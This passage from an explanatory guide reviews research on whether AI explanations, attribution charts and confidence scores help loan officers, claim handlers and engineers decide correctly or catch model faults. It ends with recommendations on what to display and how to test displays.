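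Another cause is that people often lack the knowledge to correct the AI. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy cases and 60 of 100 hard ones right, while a loan officer working alone would get 80 and 55. An officer who follows the model on the easy cases and decides the hard ones alone gets 145 right, fewer than the 150 the model gets by itself. If the officer could get 75 of the hard cases right, perhaps after phoning the applicants, the total would be 165. Zhang and colleagues found that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, which they think is why confidence scores did not improve accuracy in their experiment.

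Checking also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide it isn't worth it. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

This helps explain why a bar chart of attributions helps a loan officer so little. The officer can already see the three missed payments, and knowing that they added 0.7 to the score does not show whether the applicant will repay. But when the insurance assistant quotes an exclusion clause, the handler can read it in seconds and see whether it applies.

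Developers can also train a language model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained one on records of people judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. People who read its explanations were right 63.8% of the time overall and 60.8% of the time on AI-written texts. None of the five ordinary kinds of explanation raised accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

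The same experiment gives reason not to test explanations on simulated users. When a language model stood in for the participants, it was right 76.4% of the time even with explanations that had not had this training. Explanations trained on the model's decisions also helped real people less than those trained on human decisions.

### Whether attributions help engineers find faults

An engineer has more time than a loan officer and can test a suspicion by changing the data and running the model again. The best-known success with explanations is a 2016 experiment by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME. They deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10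 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Uber's discovery of a faulty data pipeline is a more practical example, but nobody counted the faults that the attributions missed.

The husky test was easy because anyone can see snow and knows that it isn't part of a dog. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied cases where the user doesn't know which false cue to look for. The attribution methods and other explanations they tested were ineffective at detecting such cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model depended on a false cue when it did not. In an earlier study by the same group, people asked to identify defective models relied mainly on the models' predictions and failed to use the attributions to find the defects.

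Professionals misread these tools too. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and a readable additive model to look for common problems in a dataset and model, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as evidence that the model was ready to use. A team that gives its engineers SHAP charts should therefore train them to read the charts, and can plant faults, as in section 4, to check that the engineers find them as well as the software does.

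### What to show, and to whom

The evidence best supports starting with the AI's answer and a calibrated confidence score when the user is a loan officer or claims handler. Zhang's wording, "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar cases, is easier to understand than a decimal and makes clear that the score describes a group of cases. The score is most useful to someone who can get information the model doesn't have. If the officer has only the model's inputs, routing cases by a fixed threshold, as in section 7, may work better than asking the officer to interpret the score.

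The insurance assistant should show the relevant clause and its date on the screen, since most people won't follow a link. One suggestion from the 2025 experiment is to place sources above the explanation. The assistant should also flag unusual facts, such as damage that predates the policy, because a plain warning helped and a visible formula did not.

For expensive decisions, the handler can record a verdict before seeing the assistant's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Together, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people rated the most effective designs worst. These methods also take time, so they make little sense for routine claims. Bansal and colleagues tried a milder approach, showing evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People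 then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but were no more accurate overall.

The loan officer's screen should not show attribution charts unless a test shows that they improve decisions. The same applies to a written explanation that the handler has no practical way to check. Engineers and auditors need the attributions, and a refused applicant is still entitled to reasons, even if those reasons don't help the officer decide.

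A company can run that test by taking past cases with known outcomes, including enough where the AI was wrong, and randomly assigning them to different displays. Measuring user satisfaction is not a substitute, since people tend to like explanations even when the explanations don't improve their accuracy. The insurer would need about 2,600 decisions for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83%, and more if a few handlers made most of the decisions.
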